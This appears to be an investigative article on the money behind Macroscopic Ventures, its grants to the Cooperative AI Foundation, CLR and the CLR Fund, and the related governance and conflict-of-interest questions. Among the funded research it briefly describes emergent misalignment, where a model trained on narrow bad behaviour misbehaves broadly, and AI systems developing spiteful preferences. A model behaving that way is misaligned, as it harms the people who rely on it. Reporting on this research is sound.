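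Any shares that Macroscopic still holds from those early rounds must be worth many times what it paid, but there is no public figure for its stake. The size of the rounds is a poor guide to that stake because several investors shared each one. Anthropic has also issued many more shares since then, so an early holding is now a smaller fraction of the company. Macroscopic may have sold some or all of its shares before the flotation. The forum's entry on Macroscopic lists the two rounds as "past investments", which could mean that it bought the shares some time ago or that it no longer owns them.

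Macroscopic appears to have more money than it had in 2023. In *Macroscopic Ventures*, its page on the nonprofit jobs website Idealist, it describes itself as a team of 14 that spends up to $100 million a year on grants and investments and expects to spend "significantly more" in future. Its grants alone came to about $30 million in 2025. An organisation with $150 million could not spend $100 million a year for long. The extra money might have come from the Anthropic shares, other investments or new donors. Macroscopic's statutes rule out any commercial interest, so any gains should go towards its stated purposes.

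### Should a charity use this money?

Other charities faced a similar question when FTX failed. Topos Institute's *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) says the institute declined a grant from the foundation connected with a research retreat. The British and American charities of Effective Ventures, which ran several effective altruism projects, paid the bankrupt company a total of $26.8 million. A spokesperson said in Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* that the British charity's share equalled everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

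The Logic's *Ottawa’s Heart Institute promises to return US$250,000 grant from bankrupt FTX empire* also reported on Western University in Ontario, which had received $150,000 for research on resilient food sources. The university, however, said it would wait for the FTX Foundation to ask for the money before returning it.

Macroscopic has a better case than these charities for keeping what it received. The charities took gifts from FTX or its foundation, and Effective Ventures took them in the year FTX collapsed. Donnelly gave his money about three years before the collapse, and if his lawyer is right, it was his own pay. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of seven charges of fraud and conspiracy, but we don't normally expect employees to return their wages because their company's founder committed crimes.

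Unlike ordinary wages, Macroscopic's FTT became twenty times more valuable within weeks. Its profit came from people who bought FTT on the open market, and the token was worth buying only as long as people trusted FTX. Those who bought it in 2019 or 2020 had plenty of time to sell at a profit, so the worst losses fell on people who still held FTT, or had money on the exchange, in November 2022. Macroscopic's early sales did not cause those losses. Someone who thinks FTT never had much real value might still say that Macroscopic owes the victims something, whether or not a court would agree.

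A suffering-focused donor could reply that the money does more good where it is. Giving it to FTX's creditors would help some people who lost their savings, but it would also help investors who had bought claims at a discount, and it would leave less for preventing extreme suffering. This argument appeals to people who judge actions by their results, but it would also excuse keeping almost any money, however the donor got it, and others may stop trusting charities that reason this way.

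Relying on one volatile asset also put the people Macroscopic funded at risk. In *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) warned that it might struggle to maintain its operations without Macroscopic's continued support, and it did face a shortfall after FTX failed. The effective altruism movement as a whole may have been less exposed than a charity with one main funder. In *Crypto markets, EA funding and optics*, an EA Forum discussion from when FTX was still giving, one participant worried about the movement's reputation but thought there was little risk that a further fall in cryptocurrency would end good projects, because the movement was spending only a small part of its wealth each year.

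The Anthropic shares raise a different problem. Macroscopic funds research on the dangers of advanced AI, but while it holds the shares it also profits when a company building that technology does well. It supports work on AI governance too, and strict rules could reduce the value of its shares. Even if this never affected a decision, applicants who wanted to criticise Anthropic might hesitate to ask for a grant. A defender could say that Anthropic would have found other investors anyway, and that the profits now pay for safety research.

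Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected to the wealth the IPO gave employees with ties to effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new money was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Neither was discussing Macroscopic, whose conflict of interest is narrower and easier to deal with. It could sell any shares it still has, or at least publish how many it holds.

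## How was the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding grant made and paid?

Macroscopic's wealth was nearing its peak when it promised the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) $15 million. A commentary in *Nature* made the plan public on 4 May 2021. CAIF did not yet exist as a legal body, and on its first website it described itself as a "forthcoming charitable entity" with an "initial" commitment from Macroscopic, then known as CERR. It had five prospective trustees, including Macroscopic's Ruairi Donnelly.

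In a three-sentence statement on the site, CERR confirmed the sum, described itself as a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations, and endorsed CAIF's mission of supporting research to make advanced AI more cooperative "for the benefit of all of humanity". The statement did not mention suffering, s-risks or extortion, so someone who knew nothing else about CERR would have taken it for an ordinary science funder.

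CAIF later shortened the end of its mission statement to "for the benefit of all". The new wording could include animals and digital minds, which matter to many suffering-focused donors. CAIF's more modest explanation is that advances in cooperative AI may not benefit everyone, so the foundation must consider different perspectives and values.

CAIF became a company on 30 June 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for Cooperative AI Foundation (13485176)*. The Charity Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation* dates its registration as a charity to 12 December 2022, 19 months after the announcement. CAIF's legal purposes are to advance education and research, particularly on cooperative intelligence in AI, and to protect the public by promoting safe uses of AI. An English charity can spend money only on its stated purposes, so CAIF could not switch to preventing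 suffering in general even if its main donor asked it to.

### Instalments instead of an endowment

The Cooperative AI Foundation says on its website that it will use its "philanthropic endowment" to make grants. An endowment is usually money that a charity receives at the start and invests, so that the returns can cover most of its spending. At a 4% annual return, $15 million would produce $600,000 a year for as long as the investments kept their value.

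CAIF has no endowment fund. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* shows zero endowment income in every period from 2022 to 2024. Macroscopic has instead paid the grant in yearly instalments, which CAIF calls tranches, and CAIF spends the money itself. CAIF's accounts record the following amounts.

| Period | Income | Spending | Reserves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
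| Year to June 2022 | £418,725 | £292,021 | £126,704 |
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 |

The second row covers only six months, because CAIF had moved the end of its accounting year from June to December. The Charity Commission lists the period only by its end date, 31 December 2022, so the £91,509 CAIF spent can look like a full year's spending. The Commission's history also leaves out the year to June 2022, when CAIF was not yet a registered charity.

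Most of the £2.42 million had not arrived by the end of 2022. In its accounts for those six months, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2022) recorded £201,436 in the bank and about £2.26 million still owed to it, almost certainly by Macroscopic. The money owed made up about 92% of the foundation's net assets. FTX had failed in November, and some of Macroscopic's money was frozen there.

The payment arrived in 2023. By the end of that year others owed CAIF only £15,429, and its bank balance had grown by £3.4 million. Without the money, CAIF could have kept spending at its 2022 rate for about a year, but could not have made the £1.8 million in grants it approved in 2023.

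CAIF does not explain why its first large payment came so late. Macroscopic may have been waiting for CAIF to become a registered charity, which happened 19 days before the accounts closed. CAIF also had little use for the money earlier, since it had only two or three employees in 2022.

### How $11.4 million fits into $15 million

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* describes income of £1,948,409 as that year's tranche of a four-year, £8.95 million commitment from Polaris Ventures, as Macroscopic was then called. The foundation's 2024 report gives the commitment as $11.4 million and that year's tranche as $3.0 million. The two totals are the same commitment in different currencies, converted at about $1.27 to the pound.

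That is $3.6 million less than the $15 million announced in 2021. CAIF does not explain the difference or give the dates of the four years, but the amounts fit together well if those years are 2023 to 2026.

CAIF received grants of £413,991 in the year to June 2022 and recorded another £2,423,939 in the following six months. Together, these were worth about $3.5 million at the exchange rates of the time. If all of that came from Macroscopic, adding the $11.4 million gives about $14.9 million, almost exactly the sum announced.

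On this reading, the yearly amounts also look regular. The 2023 tranche was worth about $2.4 million and the 2024 tranche was $3.0 million, which leaves $6.0 million of the $11.4 million, or $3.0 million each for 2025 and 2026. The $11.4 million would then be the part of the original promise still unpaid at the start of 2023, scheduled over four years.

If the four years began in 2022 instead, the commitment and the earlier payments would total only about $12 million. Macroscopic would then either have had another $3 million to pay later or have reduced its promise. A reduction is conceivable, because Macroscopic had lost most of its reported wealth by early 2023. But *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), a job advertisement from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), still described the foundation as backed by $15 million. This is weak evidence, because organisations often reuse old descriptions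 of themselves, but the arithmetic is also more consistent with Macroscopic keeping its promise in full.

By the end of 2024, CAIF had recorded grants of £7.15 million (roughly $9 million) since it began. Macroscopic had therefore provided about 60% of the $15 million after more than three and a half years.

### Ninety-nine per cent from one donor

In 2023, Macroscopic provided £1,948,409 of CAIF's £1,970,726 income, or 98.9%. Almost all the rest was £21,393 in funding for events. Grants made up 99.7% of income in 2024. They totalled £2,360,012, which matches the $3.0 million tranche at the exchange rate of the time. Over its first three and a half years, CAIF received only about £35,000 from sources other than grants.

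A charity that relies this heavily on one donor is safer with an endowment, because the donor can't take it back or threaten to withhold the next payment. Instalments let the donor reconsider each year and keep the unpaid money invested, which gave Macroscopic a chance of growth but exposed CAIF to its donor's losses.

CAIF's accounting is some evidence of how firm the promise was. CAIF records income once it is entitled to the money, likely to receive it and able to measure the amount. A charity with an unconditional right to four years of payments would normally record the whole sum at once. CAIF recorded one tranche a year, so either Macroscopic could still withdraw later tranches or it had specified the year in which CAIF could use each one. If Macroscopic could withdraw them, CAIF's trustees would have had good reason to keep it satisfied.

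Macroscopic had much less power over a tranche once it arrived. Charities must keep restricted funds, which a donor has given for a particular purpose, separate from money they can spend on any of their work. CAIF has reported no restricted funds in any period, so Macroscopic could not legally insist, for example, that CAIF spend a third of a tranche on research into threats. It could say what it wanted in conversation, or through Donnelly, who was one of five trustees until June 2025.

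Macroscopic seems to have paid CAIF on a fixed schedule rather than adjusting its payments to what CAIF needed, perhaps because it expected CAIF to make more grants soon. At the end of 2023, CAIF had more than £2 million in reserve, which its trustees described as "way in excess" of its policy, but Macroscopic's next payment was larger than the previous one. A donor using instalments to control a charity closely would probably have reduced or delayed that payment.

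This left CAIF with reserves of £2.72 million, 18 times the minimum it aims to hold. That minimum is three months of operating costs, which CAIF put at about £150,000 in 2024. A year earlier it had put the figure at £25,000, which was much too low, since a quarter of its non-grant spending in 2023 was about £133,000. The reserves would have covered all of CAIF's spending at the 2024 rate for about 19 months, or its non-grant spending for nearly four years.

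CAIF was therefore more secure than the Center on Long-Term Risk, which had warned that it might struggle without Macroscopic. If the funding had suddenly ended, CAIF would have stopped making most new grants fairly soon, but its trustees would have had time to look for another donor.

CAIF kept its reserves in cash rather than in interest-bearing accounts. It earned £924 from investments in 2023 and nothing in 2024, although it began 2024 with £3.6 million in the bank. At 4% interest, which was below the Bank of England's rate throughout that year, that money would have earned about £144,000, half of what CAIF spent on PhD fellowships. EAF, by contrast, had a policy of investing its spare reserves.

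Exchange rates also affected CAIF, because Macroscopic promised the grant in dollars and CAIF keeps its accounts in pounds. CAIF lost £75,637 on foreign exchange in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024. The 2023 loss was more than it spent on recruitment and legal fees that year, but small compared with the tranche.

### Where the money went

CAIF spent £4.46 million between its founding and the end of 2024, about 69% of it on grants, including fellowships. The table groups the items in CAIF's accounts under broader headings.

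| | Year to June 2022 | July to Dec 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, other than fellowships | £241,779 | £12,750 | £1,811,577 | £750,096 |
| PhD fellowships | – | – | – | £278,142 |
| Events | £26,010 | £1,622 | £148,313 | £249,931 |
| Staff | £20,143 | £41,197 | £165,473 | £381,545 |
| Everything else | £4,089 | £35,940 | £219,894 | £72,173 |

By the end of 2024, CAIF had awarded 43% of its recorded income in grants and fellowships and spent 8% on staff, 6% on events and 5% on other costs. The remaining 38% was in reserve.

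Nearly all the 2023 grants went to universities. Stanford received the most, £392,695, followed by Carnegie Mellon with £308,855 and Harvard with £293,158. The other universities were Cornell, the University of California, the University of Washington, Bonn and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One individual received £10,000. CAIF had hoped to award $1.18 million that year and awarded almost twice as much.

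These headings overlap. The MIT grant, which the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists at $134,175, paid for a contest at a major AI conference, and CAIF also runs its own contests and conferences. In 2024, the grants included £54,544 to MATS and £14,533 to Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, two programmes that train people to do AI research. The sums for pure research are therefore somewhat smaller than those in the first row.

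CAIF's recorded spending also differs from the cash it paid out, because it normally counts the whole of a grant when it makes the offer, even if it will pay the researchers over several years. In 2023 it recorded £2.35 million of spending but paid out only about £0.8 million. In 2024 it recorded £1.73 million and paid out about £2 million. At the end of 2024 it still had £3.96 million in the bank, more than half of all the income it had ever recorded. It already owed about £1.3 million of this, probably mostly to researchers with grants.

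Staff costs more than doubled in 2024 while the other grants fell by 59%, so staff's share of spending rose from 7% to 22%. CAIF had only six employees on average, one of whom earned more than £90,000, and its trustees received no pay or expenses. It was also doing more of its own research and policy work, so the team's growth is not in itself a sign of waste. But spending had shifted away from paying outside researchers, which was the purpose CAIF listed first in 2021.

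Money spent is a poor measure of research done, especially this early. Tilli (March 2025) noted in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the grants were for projects still under way, and that their long-term effects were hard to judge. CAIF's evidence of success at that point was mostly about activity and participants' opinions. For example, 74% of attendees at its 2024 summer school said it made them more interested in a career in cooperative AI.

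### 350 applications and three grants

CAIF introduced a new application process for 2024, with four deadlines between January and October. It received a little over 350 applications and funded three, fewer than one in a hundred, for a total of £657,000. CAIF had also asked two other applicants to revise their proposals. Funding both would have added about £170,000 and raised the success rate to about 1.4%.

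The three grants probably went to the University of Michigan, the University of Washington and Harvard. In the accounts, the grants to these universities total £678,818, slightly more than the £657,000 CAIF announced. A change in exchange rates could explain the difference.

The trustees had expected to award up to £1.57 million in new research funding in 2024 if they received enough good proposals. They awarded 42% of that, so CAIF had enough money to fund some of the applications it turned down.

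A round like this takes up a lot of researchers' time. If each of the 350 applicants spent 20 hours on a proposal, a cautious guess for a research grant, they spent 7,000 hours in total, or about four years of full-time work, for three grants. CAIF recognised the problem and, for 2025, described more precisely what it wanted to fund and asked for full proposals only from the best applicants in a first stage. It also added grants for people early in their careers. By July 2025, it had made four more grants that it had not yet published (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

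The PhD fellowship was much easier to get. CAIF chose 16 fellows from 150 applicants and fully funded eight of them. The other eight received some benefits, such as membership of the programme, but not the full package.

### Who approves a grant

Unpaid outside experts review applications, and a Grantmaking Committee, which includes external advisers, recommends which to fund. Who makes the final decision depends on the size of the grant. In its 2023 accounts, CAIF reported that its two executives could approve grants of less than £200,000, while larger ones went to the trustees. In the 2024 accounts, the limit had fallen to £50,000, although the executives could still make other spending decisions of up to £200,000.

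The new limit let the executives approve only small grants without the board. Five of the eight institutions that received grants in 2023 were awarded less than £200,000 each, so the executives could have approved those grants alone. Under the new limit, all eight would probably have gone to the trustees. All three university grants in the 2024 accounts were also above £50,000.

CAIF gives no reason for lowering the limit. The trustees might reasonably have wanted to review grants more closely after the total rose from almost nothing to £1.8 million in a year. The change also gave Donnelly a vote on grants that CAIF's staff could previously have made without him. He had one of five votes, and the Charity Commission lists CAIF as having policies on conflicts of interest, which might require a trustee to stand aside. CAIF's accounts do not record how any trustee voted on a grant.

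The related-party section of CAIF's accounts, which covers people and organisations with close ties to the charity, does not mention Donnelly's two roles and reports no transactions for 2023 or 2024. Yet CAIF received nearly all its income in both years from Macroscopic, and Donnelly was president of Macroscopic's board in June 2023.

This may not be an error, because under the accounting standard CAIF follows, two organisations are not necessarily related just because they share a director. The auditors checked whether CAIF had disclosed all related-party transactions and raised no objection. Still, the note gives an outsider little information. To discover the connection, which one sentence in the accounts could have explained, they would have to read the list of trustees at the front of the accounts, find the donor's name in the list of achievements and look up Macroscopic's board in the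 Swiss register.

### After the last tranche

If the four years run from 2023 to 2026, the founding grant is almost used up. CAIF's accounts for 2025 should show whether another $3.0 million arrived that year. CAIF had filed them by the summer of 2026, according to *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a listing based on official company data.

As of September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had not announced a new commitment from Macroscopic on its blog. One may still exist, because the blog did not announce the four-year schedule either, and CAIF mentioned that only in its accounts. The word "initial" in the 2021 announcement suggested that more money might follow, but CAIF's current description of the commitment omits it.

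CAIF is looking for other donors. Its advertisement for a chief executive in spring 2026 listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would start in October. Gillian Hadfield, the chair of the trustees, wanted CAIF to "accelerate and scale its efforts". Goebelbecker's start date probably falls in the last few months that the 2021 promise was meant to cover, so she will have to raise money for existing work as well as any expansion.

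Larger funders have begun to take part. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invited proposals for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. ARIA is a British government research funding agency. Google's charitable arm is also supporting the call. Researchers can apply for up to $1 million each from a fund of up to $10 million, which is two-thirds of what Macroscopic promised in 2021 for all of CAIF's work.

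The announcement does not give each partner's contribution or state whether the money will pass through CAIF. If the partners pay researchers directly, CAIF could still depend on Macroscopic for nearly all its own costs. If $2.5 million a year of the new money went through CAIF's accounts alongside a $3.0 million tranche from Macroscopic, Macroscopic's share of CAIF's income would fall from 99% to about 55%.

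## What else did the network's money pay for?

The $15 million for CAIF is the network's largest known gift. Macroscopic also paid for a university laboratory, research on the minds of animals and AI systems, and part of CLR's budget, though it has published few of the amounts. The much smaller CLR Fund gave away about $1.6 million between 2018 and early 2026 and lists every grant. For several years its managers also explained why they had approved each grant and what worried them about it.

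### A laboratory for Vincent Conitzer

In September 2021, four months after the CAIF announcement, Macroscopic committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to help set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), according to an older EA Forum wiki entry, *Polaris Ventures*. The lab was for Vincent Conitzer, who was moving from Duke University back to the department where he had earned his PhD. CAIF added $500,000, which it lists as a grant for 2021 to 2025. CAIF got nearly all its income from Macroscopic, so almost all of the $3.5 million came from Macroscopic.

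According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the lab aims to create foundations of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. Game theorists developed their subject with people, companies and states in mind. A person can't show an opponent exactly how they will decide, or play against a perfect copy of themselves, but a computer program can do both. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer argues that designers usually take human beings as their model and so overlook agents fundamentally unlike us. Such agents might avoid some of the problems that catch human players, but many of researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even beliefs don't apply to them.

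Conitzer gave a broader audience more familiar reasons in Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. A self-driving car can't stop to ask a human what to do, and no team of human moderators can read everything on a social network. He said independent AI systems had so far interacted in few situations, but he expected many more. Macroscopic said in the announcement that cooperative intelligence should be an important part of AI systems but, like CAIF, did not mention suffering.

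The gift was about six times the largest grant CAIF made in 2023. Unlike most project grants, it paid for a group with its own postdoctoral researchers and PhD students, who could keep working on the subject after any one project ended.

### CLR and its office

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) confirms in its accounts that Macroscopic funds it, but does not say by how much. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2022), which covers the new charity's first eighteen months, records £2,731,439 in unrestricted gifts from related parties, or 81% of its income. Macroscopic was probably one of these parties, because Ruairi Donnelly chaired CLR's board at the time. EAF was probably another. If both were, Macroscopic gave CLR less than that total in unrestricted gifts over the period.

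From July 2021 to the end of 2024, CLR received £8.4 million (roughly $10.5 million) in grants from all institutions. Some of this came from other foundations, so Macroscopic must have given CLR considerably less in those years than it had promised CAIF.

CLR's income has been falling. The Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* shows £3.04 million in 2023 and £2.31 million in 2024. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) show that a surprising amount of that year's spending went on its London office:

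- £602,134 on rent and maintenance
- £115,000 for "dilapidation", the cost of returning rented premises to their original condition
- £281,849 in depreciation, mostly on improvements and fittings that CLR could not take with it when it gave up the lease

Together these came to about £1.0 million, compared with £857,000 for staff. Part of this was the one-off cost of leaving, and the depreciation reflects money CLR had spent earlier, so later years won't have the same office costs. But CLR spent £567,000 improving its premises in its first eighteen months as a charity, and it gave up the lease at the end of 2024. A donor might reasonably have preferred a cheaper building and more researchers.

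The rest paid for research on threats, commitments and the behaviour of language models, as well as a summer fellowship for ten people and an online introduction to s-risks for 23. CLR has also received some of Macroscopic's money indirectly, through the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation granted £74,344 to the CLR researcher Mia Taylor for 2025–26 to study how AI systems develop preferences about what happens to others, including spiteful ones. Taylor's project tests whether a model shown more examples of behaviour that fits a goal is more likely to pick up that goal in later training.

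### Minds, laws and malevolent people

In May 2024 New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which studies the ethics of nonhuman minds, received a $6 million endowment. Macroscopic, then called Polaris Ventures, gave $1 million and another grantmaker, The Navigation Fund, gave $5 million, according to the program's *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*.

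The money turned a two-year-old programme into a permanent centre under the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Daily Nous' *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center* (2024) quotes the centre's mission of advancing understanding of "the sentience and moral status of nonhumans, including animals and AIs". This mission is close to the donors' original concern, since the scale of many s-risks depends on whether digital minds can suffer. The gift was an endowment, so the centre's funding is more secure than CAIF's, which comes in yearly instalments.

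The other grants are harder to trace. The EA Forum's current wiki entry on Macroscopic names the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) as a past grantee but gives no amount or date. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute grew out of a group that met at Harvard Law School in 2019 to find the most useful questions for legal research. The forum also lists GovAI's October 2021 relaunch announcement under Macroscopic. That suggests some connection, and possibly a grant, but the wiki entry does not name GovAI as a grantee.

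Granted AI, a commercial service for people looking for grants, also lists the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rethink Priorities and Eleos AI as recipients, but gives no amounts for these three. It is not a very reliable source. For instance, it describes Macroscopic's $100 million plan as entirely grants, but Macroscopic says the figure includes investments.

Macroscopic's description of its work has also changed. In 2023 the forum's entry still listed mostly academic fields, much like those in Macroscopic's statutes. In a job advertisement for someone to run its finances and compliance, Macroscopic now lists these priorities:

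- AI governance, AI policy, AI welfare and cooperative AI
- reducing risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors
- animal welfare

The second of these has roots in the same circle. David Althaus, Macroscopic's vice-president in 2023, wrote an essay on malevolent actors with Tobias Baumann in 2020. The worry is that a cruel or fanatical person might gain control of very powerful AI. According to the forum's entry, Macroscopic tries to make this less likely through compute governance (controlling who can use large numbers of AI chips) and better information security, which makes AI systems harder to steal. Cooperative AI research would do little about a dictator whose AI systems obey perfectly, so a donor who worries about cruelty has good reason to fund both kinds of work.

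### How much goes to cooperative AI?

Macroscopic granted about $30 million in 2025. It does not publish a breakdown by field, but the known grants allow a rough estimate of how much goes to cooperative AI each year.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CAIF | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| FOCAL | $0 | $0.6 million |
| CLR | $0 | $2.7 million |
| Total | $3.0 million | $6.3 million |
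| Share of about $10 million in 2024 | 30% | 63% |
| Share of about $30 million in 2025 | 10% | 21% |

The CAIF figure is the 2024 instalment and the probable one for 2025. The low estimate assumes Macroscopic had already paid FOCAL in full and gave CLR nothing. It is too low for 2024, because CLR reports receiving money from Macroscopic that year. The high estimate spreads FOCAL's $3 million evenly over 2021 to 2025. It also attributes all of CLR's 2024 institutional grants to Macroscopic, assumes the same amount for 2025, and counts all of CLR's work as cooperative AI, so it is probably too high.

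A reasonable guess for cooperative AI's share in 2025 is about 15%. It could be higher if Macroscopic made cooperative AI grants that nobody has listed. The 2024 percentages are less certain because the $10 million total comes only from Granted AI.

If both totals are about right, Macroscopic tripled its giving in one year, mostly for other things. Cooperative AI's share fell from perhaps half to around a sixth, though the amount it received may not have fallen. In 2026, another $3.0 million for CAIF would be 3% of the $100 million that Macroscopic may spend, though investments could account for much of that total. CAIF is now looking for its next commitment. Macroscopic can easily afford to keep funding it, but cooperative AI has to compete with more causes for Macroscopic's attention.

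### The CLR Fund's 46 grants

The CLR Fund gives mostly to individuals, whom small donors would struggle to find or assess themselves. Its managers decide by simple majority. They cap university overheads at 10%, and they do not fund CLR itself because that would be a conflict of interest.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, totaling $1,391,501, £190,655 and €2,500. At $1.25 to the pound and $1.08 to the euro, the total is about $1.63 million, a little more than half of Macroscopic's gift to FOCAL. The table uses the fund's own categories.

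| Purpose | Grants | Approximate total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 25 | $777,000 | 48% |
| Study | 12 | $691,000 | 42% |
| Teaching buy-outs | 4 | $134,000 | 8% |
| Career support | 5 | $30,000 | 2% |

A teaching buy-out pays for a researcher to teach less. Career support included a six-month stipend for a college consultant to help a committed supporter transfer to a better university.

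The eight largest grants, all above $75,000, make up 55% of the money, and the 16 grants of about $10,000 or less make up 5%. The smallest, $1,300, went to Anders Cairns Woodruff for research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

About half the money went to people working on bargaining, cooperation or systems with many AI agents. That includes students in those fields but not Kaj Sotala, who received $50,083 to study the mind as a collection of agents. About $97,000 went to three projects on wild animals, and part of a $26,000 grant paid for a survey of attitudes to their suffering. The fund has also paid for research on spreading life to other planets and on the moral psychology of digital minds.

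The fund has almost stopped making grants. It has listed three since the start of 2025, totaling about $7,800. The fund still had £127,507 at the end of 2024, so lack of money was probably not the cause. CLR did change its leadership around then, but it planned to keep considering applications.

### Bargaining agents and a theory of cooperation

The largest grant was $251,060 to the University of Michigan in October 2021, for two years of work under the computer scientist Michael Wellman. It paid for some of Wellman's time, part of a senior research scientist's time, a graduate student, travel and computing.

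Wellman's method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, is for games too large to write out in advance as a table. The threat game in Clifton's agenda fits in a small table because each player has only two choices, but two bargaining programs may make thousands of different offers in any order. Researchers pick a few strategies for each side, simulate every pairing many times and enter the average results in a smaller table. They then look for the stable outcomes in this table, train a new strategy that does better against them, add it and repeat. When training no longer produces a better strategy, the table is a fair guide to how the full game would go.

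People worried about AI conflict can use this research to measure how often a given design of bargaining agent fails to reach a deal, and whether stubborn agents drive out flexible ones. The fund hoped that Wellman's publications would draw other researchers to bargaining problems, and that his team's software would save them work. The fund's managers disagreed about the merit of the research but concluded that it was "a bet worth taking". They were more confident about Wellman, who had worked in the field for a long time and took the risks of advanced AI seriously.

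The fund granted Nisan Stiennon $81,000 in May 2021 for purely theoretical work. The money let Stiennon spend a year studying what it means for two agents to cooperate, instead of taking a job in industry. The fund wanted a definition of "trying to cooperate" under which any two agents that are both trying to cooperate will succeed.

Such a definition is hard to write. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe from exploitation, but it won't cooperate with an equally cooperative program that someone else wrote. A program that first works out what the other will do can run without ever finishing, because the other may be trying to do the same. Stiennon proposed to use reflective oracles and domain theory. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what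 a program will do, even if that program also consults the oracle. Domain theory is a branch of mathematics that can describe computations that never finish.

The fund considered the question central to CLR's agenda but was unsure whether Stiennon had chosen the best methods. Its evidence that he could do the work was his CV, one reference and a conversation with a CLR staff member. That is not much evidence for an $81,000 grant, though a small fund considering an unusual researcher may not be able to get much more.

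### A year without teaching

In October 2019 the fund paid £66,000, then worth $81,503, to free the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed from teaching for a year. Ahmed planned to study evidential decision theory and write another book about it.

In evidential decision theory, the best action is the one that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In its main rival, causal decision theory, only what the action brings about matters. The two theories give different answers when, for example, two AI systems running nearly the same software must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 units, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5.

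A causal reasoner refuses, because it can't influence the other system and gets more by refusing whatever the other does. An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence of what its near-copy will choose. If the two make the same choice with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from refusing. Cooperating has the higher expected value whenever *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two evidential reasoners that are similar enough would therefore get 3 each, compared with 1 each for two causal reasoners.

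This is why a fund concerned with AI conflict paid for academic philosophy. It hoped that a better understanding of such reasoning might eventually lead to more cooperative outcomes between competing AI systems, and noted that few academic philosophers accepted alternatives to causal decision theory. It said it was unsure whether the work would ever apply to AI safety, which seems right, because a great deal has to go well for a philosophy book to influence the design of an AI system. The fund's second, more modest reason for the grant was to gain experience of funding academics.

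An earlier buy-out of $27,450, in 2018, let Daniel Kokotajlo, then a philosophy student in North Carolina, spend twice as much time on a related question. The question was whether AI systems that never interact might still influence each other's decisions by reasoning about one another. Kokotajlo later joined CLR and led a small research project there.

### Paying for students

The study grants went mainly to people whom the managers expected to contribute for decades. Caspar Oesterheld, a fourth-year PhD student in computer science at Duke, received $50,000 in 2021 and later another $50,000. The money was meant to give Oesterheld more time for research and travel to collaborators. The managers thought this especially valuable because Oesterheld was likely to move to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon devoted to the same research. That description fits FOCAL, so the network was probably funding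 both the lab and one of its first students.

Johannes Treutlein received $144,579 for a master's degree at the University of Toronto, focused on how several AI agents learn together. The original grant of about $95,600 covered fees, living costs and small time-saving expenses, such as renting a flat near the university. The fund added $24,186 when the pandemic delayed the start of the course and about $24,800 when Treutlein extended it. He had already co-written work on evidential decision theory and given up a successful career in music to work on problems that seemed more important. The fund's managers accepted that he did not intend to make s-risks his main subject, but hoped he would contribute occasionally.

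The $83,343 given to Anthony DiGiovanni had the clearest results. DiGiovanni was a PhD student in statistics at Michigan and would otherwise have had to teach an introductory class. The first payment, $36,081, was meant to free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks. That is about $160 an hour, which is high for a student, but about 70% of the payment was tuition.

DiGiovanni later joined CLR. In 2022 he wrote *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* with Jesse Clifton and Samuel Martin. In 2024 he worked with Clifton and another colleague, Macé, on two papers about safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The surrogate goal is the best-known example. One of the papers is about games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs,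 which is close to the setting Stiennon proposed to study.

The grant probably helped, but DiGiovanni might well have ended up at CLR anyway, because CLR had already accepted him for its summer fellowship. Much the same is true of Martin, who received £86,000 in total to connect research on multi-agent AI with specific ways it might prevent a catastrophe.

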